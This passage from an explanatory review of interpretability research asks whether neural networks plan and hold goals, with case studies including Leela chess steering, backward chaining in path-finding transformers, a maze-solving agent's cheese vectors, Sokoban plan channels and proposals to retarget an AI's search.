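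Most of the tools could miss even a shared weight. If w is the same on every input, training can build it into the network's weights, so the network never computes it as an activation. A probe can't learn to read a quantity that doesn't vary. Researchers would have to edit the network's weights or compare models whose training differed, as Nainani and colleagues did with a model before and after instruction tuning.

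A person's desire usually shows in several ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, feels an urge for one if she doesn't, enjoys the thought of tea and keeps returning to it. When these tendencies occur together, it is natural to suppose that a single state causes them. For a language model, most of the evidence is a record of choices, which separate rules could produce just as well as a single preference.

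The dispositional view is enough to predict choices in situations like those already tested. It is less useful in new situations, where a shared score would still apply but there may be no stored rule. The difference also affects how hard a preference is to remove. A single edit to a shared weight might be enough, whereas a disposition spread over thousands of associations would require retraining in many contexts, which might still miss some of the associations.

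## Can a network find the winning move and prefer another?

In thousands of chess puzzles, an intermediate layer of the Leela network ranks the winning move first, but the network then plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned tendency towards safe play, which overrides a solution the network has already computed. If they are right, a network can compute a plan without acting on it.

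### Reading a move at every layer

The evidence comes from reading Leela's answer at intermediate layers with the logit lens. This is harder than in most recent language models, because Leela rescales the residual stream after every addition. With h for the vectors and f for an attention or feed-forward part, each step computes

$$h_\ell=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(h_{\ell-1}+f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\right)$$

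To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set f to zero in all later layers but keep the rescaling. They then pass the vectors for all 64 squares to the policy head, the part of Leela that gives each legal move a probability.

The lens is untrained, which is an advantage here. A trained lens such as the tuned lens learns to reproduce the final layer's answer, so it would tend to hide cases where an earlier layer's answer was different. The lens involves one debatable choice, whether to keep the constants that later rescaling steps add. Keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

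The researchers also had the layers play matches against each other. The full network reached 2268 Elo, the usual measure of chess strength. Its second-to-last layer reached 1670, and layers 5 to 10 were all between 990 and 1090. The last layer makes Leela a much better player overall, even though it discards many correct moves.

### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct first move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the same collection as Jenner and colleagues, with the same filters for difficulty and a predictable reply. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. By comparison, Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the original filters.

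In one forgotten puzzle, Black can win by giving up a rook on g4. The network has 15 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last.

| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 (wins) | 72% | 88% | 61% | 12% |
| Rook to f1 | 0.5% | 2% | 17% | 40% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 23% |

Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, puts Black about six pawns ahead after the sacrifice and roughly level after either of the other rook moves. In another puzzle, the network only narrowly prefers a pawn move (36.12%) to a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate (35.99%).

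A puzzle also counts as forgotten if only a weak early layer ranked the correct move first, perhaps by luck. The correct move ranked first in only 44% of forgotten puzzles at the second-to-last layer, and in 63.4% after the attention step of the last layer. By definition, it ranks first in none of them at the output, so the final feed-forward step alone displaces it in nearly two thirds of cases.

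The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead (one that isn't a capture, check or sacrifice). These counts are weak evidence that Leela is being cautious. The filters taken from Jenner and colleagues favour puzzles with sacrifices, so sacrifices are probably common among the solved puzzles too. Even random mistakes would often be quiet moves, because 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, and most legal moves in a typical position are quiet.

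The forgetting itself is not peculiar to one network. Sandmann and colleagues found it in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

### Is the look-ahead still there?

All three signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in solved puzzles also appear in forgotten ones. Patching the square where the player's second move will land makes the correct first move less likely. In 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for this test, the effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square. In attention head L12H12, the link from that square to the first move's square again matters more than all the head's other links together. A probe can also find the second move's square, although the researchers had to give it the correct first move because Leela chooses a different one.

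These results don't show that look-ahead put the correct move first. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues cut the L12H12 link and read the network's answer at the second-to-last layer. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move ranked first at that layer. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other link. When they also cut the corresponding link in L13H3, a head Cruz had identified, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control.

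So in a good share of these puzzles, the last layer overrides a move that Leela favoured because of what it could play next. The true share may be higher, since the same information can travel by other routes. But Leela may have found many of the remaining solutions by recognising patterns. A LessWrong post, *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, disputes that the original experiments show Leela running an algorithm. On that view, the last layer would be resolving a conflict between two sets of learned patterns, and saying that it overrides a plan would be misleading.

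### Measuring a leaning towards safety

To find out what each layer favours, Sandmann and colleagues used the 2016 version of Stockfish, which scores positions with a handwritten formula. The formula has separate terms for features such as king safety, threats and material. If c is one of these terms, s the current position and s_m the position after move m, the leaning of layer ℓ is the change in c that its move probabilities π would produce on average:

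$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\left[c(s_m)-c(s)\right]$$

Suppose a layer assigns 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 1 point and 20% to one that worsens it by 2. Its leaning towards king safety is the probability-weighted average of these changes, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, Leela's leanings fluctuated in the early layers and changed little in the middle ones. From layer 11 onwards, it leaned increasingly towards moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and less towards moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king.

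Leela's play improves most in these same late layers, so the shift towards caution may well be right on average. The measurements also come from ordinary game positions, so they can't show that caution displaces the solution in a forgotten puzzle.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by steering. For each concept and layer, they computed the direction in the activations that would most increase the final output's leaning towards the concept. They averaged this direction over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get a single vector v, and added it to the residual stream:

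$$h'=h+\alpha\,n\,v$$

Here v has length 1, n is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers away from the concept.

The best setting steered away from moves that reduce the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. With this setting, Leela found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that were also used to choose the setting.

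The added vector is the same on every square and in every position, so it can't encode which piece should move where. That information has to come from Leela's own computation. The researchers also add the vector after the look-ahead heads L12H12 and L13H3 have run. The most natural explanation is that steering changes how Leela weighs its candidate moves, without helping it look further ahead.

Steering at an early layer could also improve the look-ahead, but it seems to work mainly through the last layer. When the researchers steered at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king, Leela recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in their general puzzle set. The correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the last layer.

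The controls matter because a push of half the typical vector length is large and the researchers had many settings to choose from. They repeatedly split 10,000 general puzzles into halves, chose the setting on one half and tested it on the other. In all 200 splits, the chosen concept was one of the four they had classed as related to safety. When steered with it, the network solved about 92% of the puzzles in the other half. Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way, did worse on average.

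Steering away from safety might also work just by making Leela play more captures and checks. Concepts that distinguish these moves from others tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 across concepts for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of Leela's own king, was only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers. So playing more captures and checks probably explains part of the effect, but not all of it.

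The steering rarely stopped Leela from solving puzzles it could already solve. On the 10,000 general puzzles, Leela solved 519 new ones and lost 129 it had solved without steering, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%.

Steering may do more damage in general play, which puzzles can't measure. Every puzzle has a winning move, often a bold one, whereas in most positions of an ordinary game a sacrifice loses a piece for nothing. A steered Leela could therefore solve more puzzles and still lose more games. Matches between the steered and unsteered networks would test this. The matches between layers show only that removing the last layer, a much cruder change than steering, lowers the network's rating by about 600 Elo points.

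### Does Leela know that the move wins?

Leela has a second output, the value head, which predicts whether the player to move will win, draw or lose. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela plays. This suggests, but does not establish, that Leela identifies the winning move and still plays another.

However, this comparison runs the network again on two new positions, each with one move already made, so there is less to foresee. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gives forgotten puzzles an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved ones. After the correct move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the rook puzzle, the estimate rises from 4.5% to 97.9%.

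Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the two heads contradict each other about the same position. If V is the value of a position and π the policy's probabilities, consistent heads should satisfy

$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

with each value taken from the original player's side. For the winning chance in forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side comes to 23.0%, close to the value head's own 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, to which the policy still gives 16.9% on average. On the puzzle position itself, then, the two heads largely agree.

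When Leela's policy head gives the winning move a low probability and its value head gives the position a low estimate, Leela may have missed the win, or the value head may be predicting that Leela won't play the move. But the value head learned from the results of games that Leela played with its search program, which nearly always finds the move, so a value head that recognised the win should predict one. Its low estimate therefore suggests that Leela doesn't recognise these positions as winning by the end of its computation, even when the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer.

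The policy head learned from the same games, but its training target was the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Sandmann and colleagues reran this search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. The target gave the correct move 93% of the weight on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The second-to-last layer was closer to the target than the output was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with only 7.3% of the solved ones.

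The last layer's adjustment therefore usually brings Leela closer to what training rewarded, but in most forgotten puzzles it moves Leela further away. The full engine usually recovers the correct move when it searches more positions. With default settings, it plays that move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when its search is limited to 8 positions, and in 99.1% when the limit is 2,048.

### Preference or expectation?

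Sandmann and colleagues call the overriding factor a prior, meaning a learned expectation that is right on average but can be wrong in a particular case. It could also reasonably be called a preference, because a single vector changes Leela's choices in thousands of positions, in the direction the concept predicts. Separate rules for separate positions would explain this less naturally.

A stricter test would be to predict which puzzles the steering will flip, using Leela's move scores and Stockfish's formula for threats. If Leela applies a general weight to safety, weakening that weight should flip the puzzles where the correct move scores slightly below the chosen move and the chosen move is much safer. The overall recovery rate of 71.7% doesn't show whether the flips follow this pattern.

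Leela's caution may also come from a mistaken belief about the position rather than a preference for safety. Its value head underrates the forgotten positions and rates the sacrifice highly only after the move has been played. The training target supports this reading. It almost never favours the safe move here, as it should if training had rewarded safety for its own sake. Caution was useful in training only because it usually leads to good moves.

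But a tendency that developed because it helped Leela win can persist where it doesn't help. To test whether Leela now favours safe moves for their own sake, researchers could collect positions in which a safe move and a risky move both clearly win and the search visits them equally often. If Leela's preference for safe moves reflects an estimate of risk, it should fade when the value head rates a win as almost certain after either move. If Leela still chose the safe move much more often, safety would be influencing its choice apart from any effect on the result.

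Whichever it is, the factor that decides the move is separate enough from the computed solution that researchers can weaken it, and the network then plays the solution. In the rook puzzle, Leela's answer at layer 10 was the right move, at 88%, but its final choice was a different move. A plan found inside a network may therefore show what the network can work out but not what it will do. The steering experiments cover only one network, which explicitly scores all its options in its last step. Researchers would have to find the equivalent step in a language model before they could try the same experiments on it.

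## How do transformers plan when the goal is stated in the input?

When the input states the goal, a transformer can plan by starting at the goal and working backwards to its next step. Researchers have traced this process most closely in a small network that finds paths through trees. Because they supply the target, they know what to look for inside the network and can change the target at will. With the couplets, they first had to discover that the target was "rabbit". But the path-finding network doesn't choose its target, so these experiments provide little evidence about why a transformer would choose one target over another.

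### Climbing from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri et al., 2024) describes a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, trained to write the path from a tree's root to a goal node. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The input lists the tree's 15 edges, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The transformer got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It had trained on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

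One tree in the paper has its root at 9 and two long branches:

- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

Suppose the goal is node 11, and the network has written the path as far as node 15 and must find the next node. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge onto its end, so the token for 11 in the edge 10 → 11 also carries "10". The same head copies the goal to the position where the network predicts the next node. From layer 2 onwards, the heads work backward from the goal. Each one finds the edge that ends at the node reached so far and retrieves the node at its start.

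| Layer | Edge found | Node reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 11 (the goal) |
| 2 | 10 → 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 → 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 → 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 → 6 | 0 |

Node 0 comes directly after node 15, so the network writes 0. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. With L layers, the network can climb at most L − 1 edges (five here), because the first layer only prepares the edges.

To test this account, they used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. According to the account, the head in layer 3 does nothing except write the node two edges above the goal, in this case 12. Its output should therefore be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has 12 in that place, however different the rest of the tree. The researchers swapped the outputs and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

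$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

Each L is a loss, and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly. For example, if guessing gave a loss of 3.5, the intact network 0.5 and the scrubbed network 0.6, the share would be 97%. The measured share was close to 100% for goals up to five edges away. Scrubbing provides stronger evidence than an ordinary patch because it tests what the head's output represents as well as whether the output matters.

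### When the goal is too far away

The network's only real choice in this tree is at the root, where it must pick node 1 or node 7. Node 1 is eight edges above the goal, and climbing five edges from the goal would reach only node 15.

To handle this, the network runs other climbs in parallel at positions whose tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as the commas between edges. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. By layer 4, the main climb has gone from 11 to 6. If one register token had meanwhile climbed from 6 to 13 and another from 13 to 9, the last layers could join the three climbs and find that 1 is the right first step.

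A probe could read these partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers then replaced the register activations with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a large effect beyond that. So the network uses the extra climbs when the path is too long for a single climb to finish in the available layers.

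The network also has a fallback that ignores the goal. The last two layers raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children, since a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. This wouldn't help at node 9, because neither 1 nor 7 is a leaf. But in a tree of 16 nodes, a long path leaves few nodes for side branches, so the fallback often favors the right child. Some of the 99.7% accuracy therefore comes from a shortcut that involves no planning. The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

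The model assigns each register token a starting node before the goal appears in the input. The choice depends partly on the token's position. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Brinkmann and colleagues partly traced this pattern to the weights of the first attention head, which match positions to node numbers. The model is therefore consistently biased towards certain subgoals, but the bias seems to do little more than spread the extra climbs over the tree. Even a bias that recurs across many inputs may not be evidence of a network's goal.

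### Searching larger graphs

Climbing one edge per layer is slow. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Kim and He found signs of a faster method in small transformers trained on graphs where several routes can lead to the same node. The network had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers propose that it records, for every node v at once, the set R of nodes within reach, and that each layer merges overlapping sets:

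$$R_{\ell+1}(v)=\bigcup_{u\in R_\ell(v)}R_\ell(u)$$

The distance covered can double with every merge. In the tree above, node 11 would start out linked only to node 10. One merge would extend its reach to 12, a second to 0, and a third to 1, which is eight edges away. Under this scheme, most of the computation doesn't depend on the goal, which is needed only to select from a map of which nodes lead to which.

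Saparov and colleagues looked for such merges in the attention patterns on 2,000 inputs. The merges explained nearly all the examples in trained networks and didn't appear in an untrained one. But the trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. A network trained on problems that required looking at most 12 steps ahead managed 13 and 14 steps but no more.

A transformer that is able to represent a search may not be able to learn it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is nine steps with six layers. The proof works by constructing suitable weights, and doesn't show that training would produce them. When Saparov and colleagues gave their networks larger graphs, fewer training runs succeeded. Making the networks bigger brought no clear improvement, and letting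 them write out the search step by step didn't solve the problem. These networks were very small, though, and the researchers don't rule out that much larger ones would learn to search.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) extended the question to large language models, using the star graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had failed. They asked only for the first node and trained each model at a single path length. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look five. GPT-5.4, the most recent model tested, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model counted as successful if it did better than chance for at least one number of branches.

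Xu and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier study did better because they trained on a mixture of short and long searches. A network that has learned to follow two edges back from the target only needs to repeat the step to follow three. If all its training problems are long, it gets no credit until it can follow the whole path. This explanation fits their finding that some models trained on shorter paths could handle longer ones that they failed to learn when trained on them directly. It also fits their control experiment, in which models that wrote out the steps back from the target solved graphs requiring 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

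The models' mistakes suggest that they too work backwards. When a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B failed on longer paths, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch but further along than the first. A model that started at the target and ran out of steps before reaching the beginning would be expected to make such errors. This evidence is indirect, and nobody has yet repeated the causal tests from the tree network on these models.

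### A language model in a grid world

A more natural test is to describe the goal in words to a model that wasn't trained specifically to find paths. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid of walls and open squares, with the agent and the goal marked, and asked for a move that would help the agent reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing, named one move, and then received the updated grid.

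On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Every move was optimal on grids without inner walls, but only 67% were optimal in dense mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to respond to the layout of the task rather than to particular directions or positions.

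Next they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent picked up the key in only 17% of runs. Under the test for instrumental goals described earlier, this drop suggests that the agent usually pursues the key only to open the door.

The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't fully suppress this association. But the prompt also explains at some length how keys and doors work, which may be enough to draw the model's attention to a key. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol and leaving out the explanation would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

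In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without the key (71% compared with 76%). The researchers don't report how often it took the same route when there was no key, so we can't tell how much of the 67% is due to the key.

### Maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B

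Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations just before and just after its written reasoning. Given the coordinates of a square, a small neural network correctly identified what was there about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps marked several squares near the true position as the agent or the goal. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for each was less than two steps from the true position on average.

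They next checked the model's mistakes against the map decoded by the probe and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but on open ground two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would look optimal even on a randomly distorted map. Their interpretation also fits poorly with the reverse comparison, in which 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. The model evidently has information about the grid that the probe doesn't recover.

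To test for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use earlier guesses to work out later ones. A prediction of N moves counted as correct only if all N were right. The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's reasoning, and 66.5% from activations after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better results, with 7.3% correct at five moves and 3.8% at seven. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations from the surroundings and longer plans towards the next move.

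The change in the next-move figure is large, but the evidence for longer plans is thin. Guessing among four directions would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, which makes 7.3% look impressive. A decoder that knew only the general direction of the goal, and chose between the two moves that lead there, would already reach

$$0.5^5\approx 3.1\%$$

The test set had 300 runs, so 7.3% is at most about 22 runs. The agent also reasons again before every move, so it doesn't need to choose its fifth move before making its first. Its later moves may be predictable from the grid alone, like the outputs of the counting model.

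None of these probe results is causal. In a separate experiment on small grids, Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once at the grid tokens did change it, but this amounts to showing the model a different grid. Patching all layers at the token just before the answer also changed the move, but this may only have replaced the move already chosen. Neither result shows that the model uses the decoded map or plan.

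Experiments on smaller transformers trained only on mazes provide causal evidence of an internal map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that switching on a feature for a connection between two squares made the network behave as if the connection existed. Switching such features off worked less reliably. The first result shows that the network uses its map, but not that it chooses a route in advance.

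### Why follow the stated goal?

In the tree network, changing the goal changes the path, and researchers can trace the new goal through the layers as it determines each step. This fits the backward half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. It also shows that a network can meet that half without ranking goals, since the procedure has no step that compares 11 with 2 as destinations.

The network may follow the stated goal simply because its first attention head copies whichever node is in the input's goal position. Training rewarded this on every example, so the network never needed a mechanism for deciding whether to follow the goal. Similarly, if someone had told the woman in the earlier example to meet them at the noodle bar, we could learn from her route that she can find it, but not why she does what people tell her.

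GPT-OSS-20B may head for the goal because the prompt asks it to, or because grids in its training data usually have a goal that the player should reach. Both explanations would lead to the same moves here. Researchers could distinguish them by keeping the goal symbol on the grid but asking the agent to go to another square or avoid the goal. If it still drifted towards the symbol, the instruction couldn't be the only thing guiding it.

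## Can an agent's goal be changed while its planning stays intact?

The most direct evidence comes from a convolutional network that solves mazes and recurrent networks that play a puzzle game, none of which are transformers. Researchers have edited a location or a route represented inside these networks, and the agent's behaviour changed to match. Such edits can redirect an agent without destroying its ability to find its way. But most of them change where the network represents its target or which route it takes there, and it is doubtful that any changes what the agent prefers.

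### Cheese or the top-right corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

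In about 5,000 mazes, the agent had to choose between the two at a "decision square", where the routes part. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. With p for the probability of reaching the cheese, the prediction has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0-b_1d_1-b_2d_2-b_3d_3$$

Here d₁ is the distance from the cheese to the corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two points. The agent is less likely to go to the cheese when any of these is large. An agent that took the best route would have little reason to respond to d₃, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close. The evidence is modest, since leaving out d₃ lowers the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

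### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

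The researchers also edited a single activation out of 32,768, by setting one point in channel 55 to a large positive value. The agent often went to the matching place in the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the edited agent was to take each step of the shortest path to the chosen square:

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The path has t steps, and π is the probability of the right move at each one. On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These figures are probabilities per step, not rates of success in reaching the target. An agent that took the right step 69.5% of the time would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move in less than 3% of attempts, though it could still arrive after a detour. The average also combines squares that are easy to steer to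 with others that are hardly reachable.

The further a square lies from the path to the top-right corner, the less likely the edited agent is to go there, though it is still more likely to do so than the unedited agent. Placing real cheese on the square works better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

Real cheese has a similarly limited effect, since the agent often ignores it when it is far from the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still usually went to the top right. The edit changed where the network represented the cheese, but the agent kept its tendency to head for the top-right corner.

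### A changed belief or a changed preference?

Editing channel 55 seems to change the network's representation of where the cheese is, which we can loosely call a belief, but not its preference between the cheese and the corner. Similarly, telling a woman on her way to lunch at a noodle bar that it has moved across the road would change her belief about where it is, but not her wish to eat there.

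The formula for p only summarises the agent's behaviour, but it distinguishes more precisely between moving the cheese, which changes the distances, and changing the agent's preference, which would change the b's. Raising b₀, for example, would make the agent more likely to pursue cheese wherever it was, and would flip choices mostly in mazes where p had been slightly below one half. Researchers could check that prediction on mazes they hadn't used to find the edit.

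In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted a maze's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. The researchers conclude that the edit probably stops the network from detecting cheese at one location, rather than weakening a preference for cheese. In many mazes, the agent behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the image. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese lay within about two squares of its position in the original maze, whereas a weaker preference should show up wherever the cheese is.

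Their "top-right vector" is a better candidate. They made it by comparing a maze with an altered copy in which a path led further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and it often worked in other mazes too. They suggest that it raises the priority of the corner. But the two mazes differed in their walls, so the vector may only signal that the way to the corner is open. One could test this by adding the vector in mazes where the way is already open. If that is all it signals, it should have little effect.

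### How a plan forms in Sokoban

The maze experiments show where the agent is heading but not whether it plans a route. Better evidence about planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no explicit model of how moves change the board.

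The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Probes on a single square's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. This comparison favors the activation probes, because a raw-board probe saw at most a 3 by 3 patch, which contains little information about boxes and targets further away. But the decoded pushes usually join up into routes from boxes to targets, and they become more accurate when the agent has to wait five moves before acting.

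Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such plans form in another network of the same design. They could read the plan without a probe because in 59 of the network's 96 channels, activity at a square indicates a future move there. For example, activity in a "box right" channel indicates that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous move, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

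A route for a box develops in roughly four steps:

1. Filters detect the boxes and targets and activate path channels on the squares around them.
2. Other filters extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. They continue a straight line more strongly than they turn a corner.
3. Walls produce negative activations. The extension filters spread these back along the path, which erases a dead end and lets another route develop.
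4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by interfering with them. In one large level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good routes, they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. They also found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other networks they trained separately.

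### What makes one route win

Arghal and colleagues decoded plans from a language model in a grid world but did not show that the model used them. Bush and colleagues also edited the plans they decoded. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

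| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 originals. The results for random vectors varied widely, so the gaps are less certain than they look, especially for boxes in the first layer. Still, the results are good evidence that the agent follows the decoded plan. The agent also solved the puzzle after the edits, so they left its planning largely intact.

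The edits also left the agent's goal intact, since the boxes still ended up on the targets. They may not have given the agent a lasting new plan, because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move. An agent that takes a long route under these conditions hasn't come to prefer long routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to studying a preference when they asked why the network usually picks the shorter route. Training deducted 0.1 points for each move, so the network might be comparing route lengths. To test this, they built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both partly drawn. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

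The network therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first, with activation strength deciding close cases. Short routes normally connect first because the filters extend every route at the same speed. The agent behaves as if it preferred short routes, but its path channels don't score routes by length or otherwise represent a preference for shorter ones. This evidence comes from a single hand-built level, but researchers can explain why one plan beats another there, which they can't do for the couplets.

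Factors unrelated to the reward also influence the choice. In a tie, for example, the connections favour "down" over "right". Moving the agent one square can also change which plan wins, and the researchers can't explain why.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the network's activations to a value function, which estimates how good each action is. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues its own goal through internal optimisation. The experiments support the claim that it optimises internally better than the claim that it has its own goal. The network builds, discards and selects routes, but it takes its targets from the image and has no apparent way of adopting a different kind of goal.

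The network's planning can be improved without changing its goal. On large zigzag levels, the activations faded before the two ends of a route could meet, and the network failed on anything bigger than 15 by 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved levels of up to 25 by 25.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes the opposite edit as a way to make advanced AI safe. Researchers would find the AI's search process and its internal concept of what its developers want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then make that concept the target of the search. This method, which he calls retargeting the search, assumes that the AI has such a concept and that it plans using a general search process that can work towards many different targets. Wentworth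 acknowledges that either assumption could fail and that someone would still have to choose the right target.

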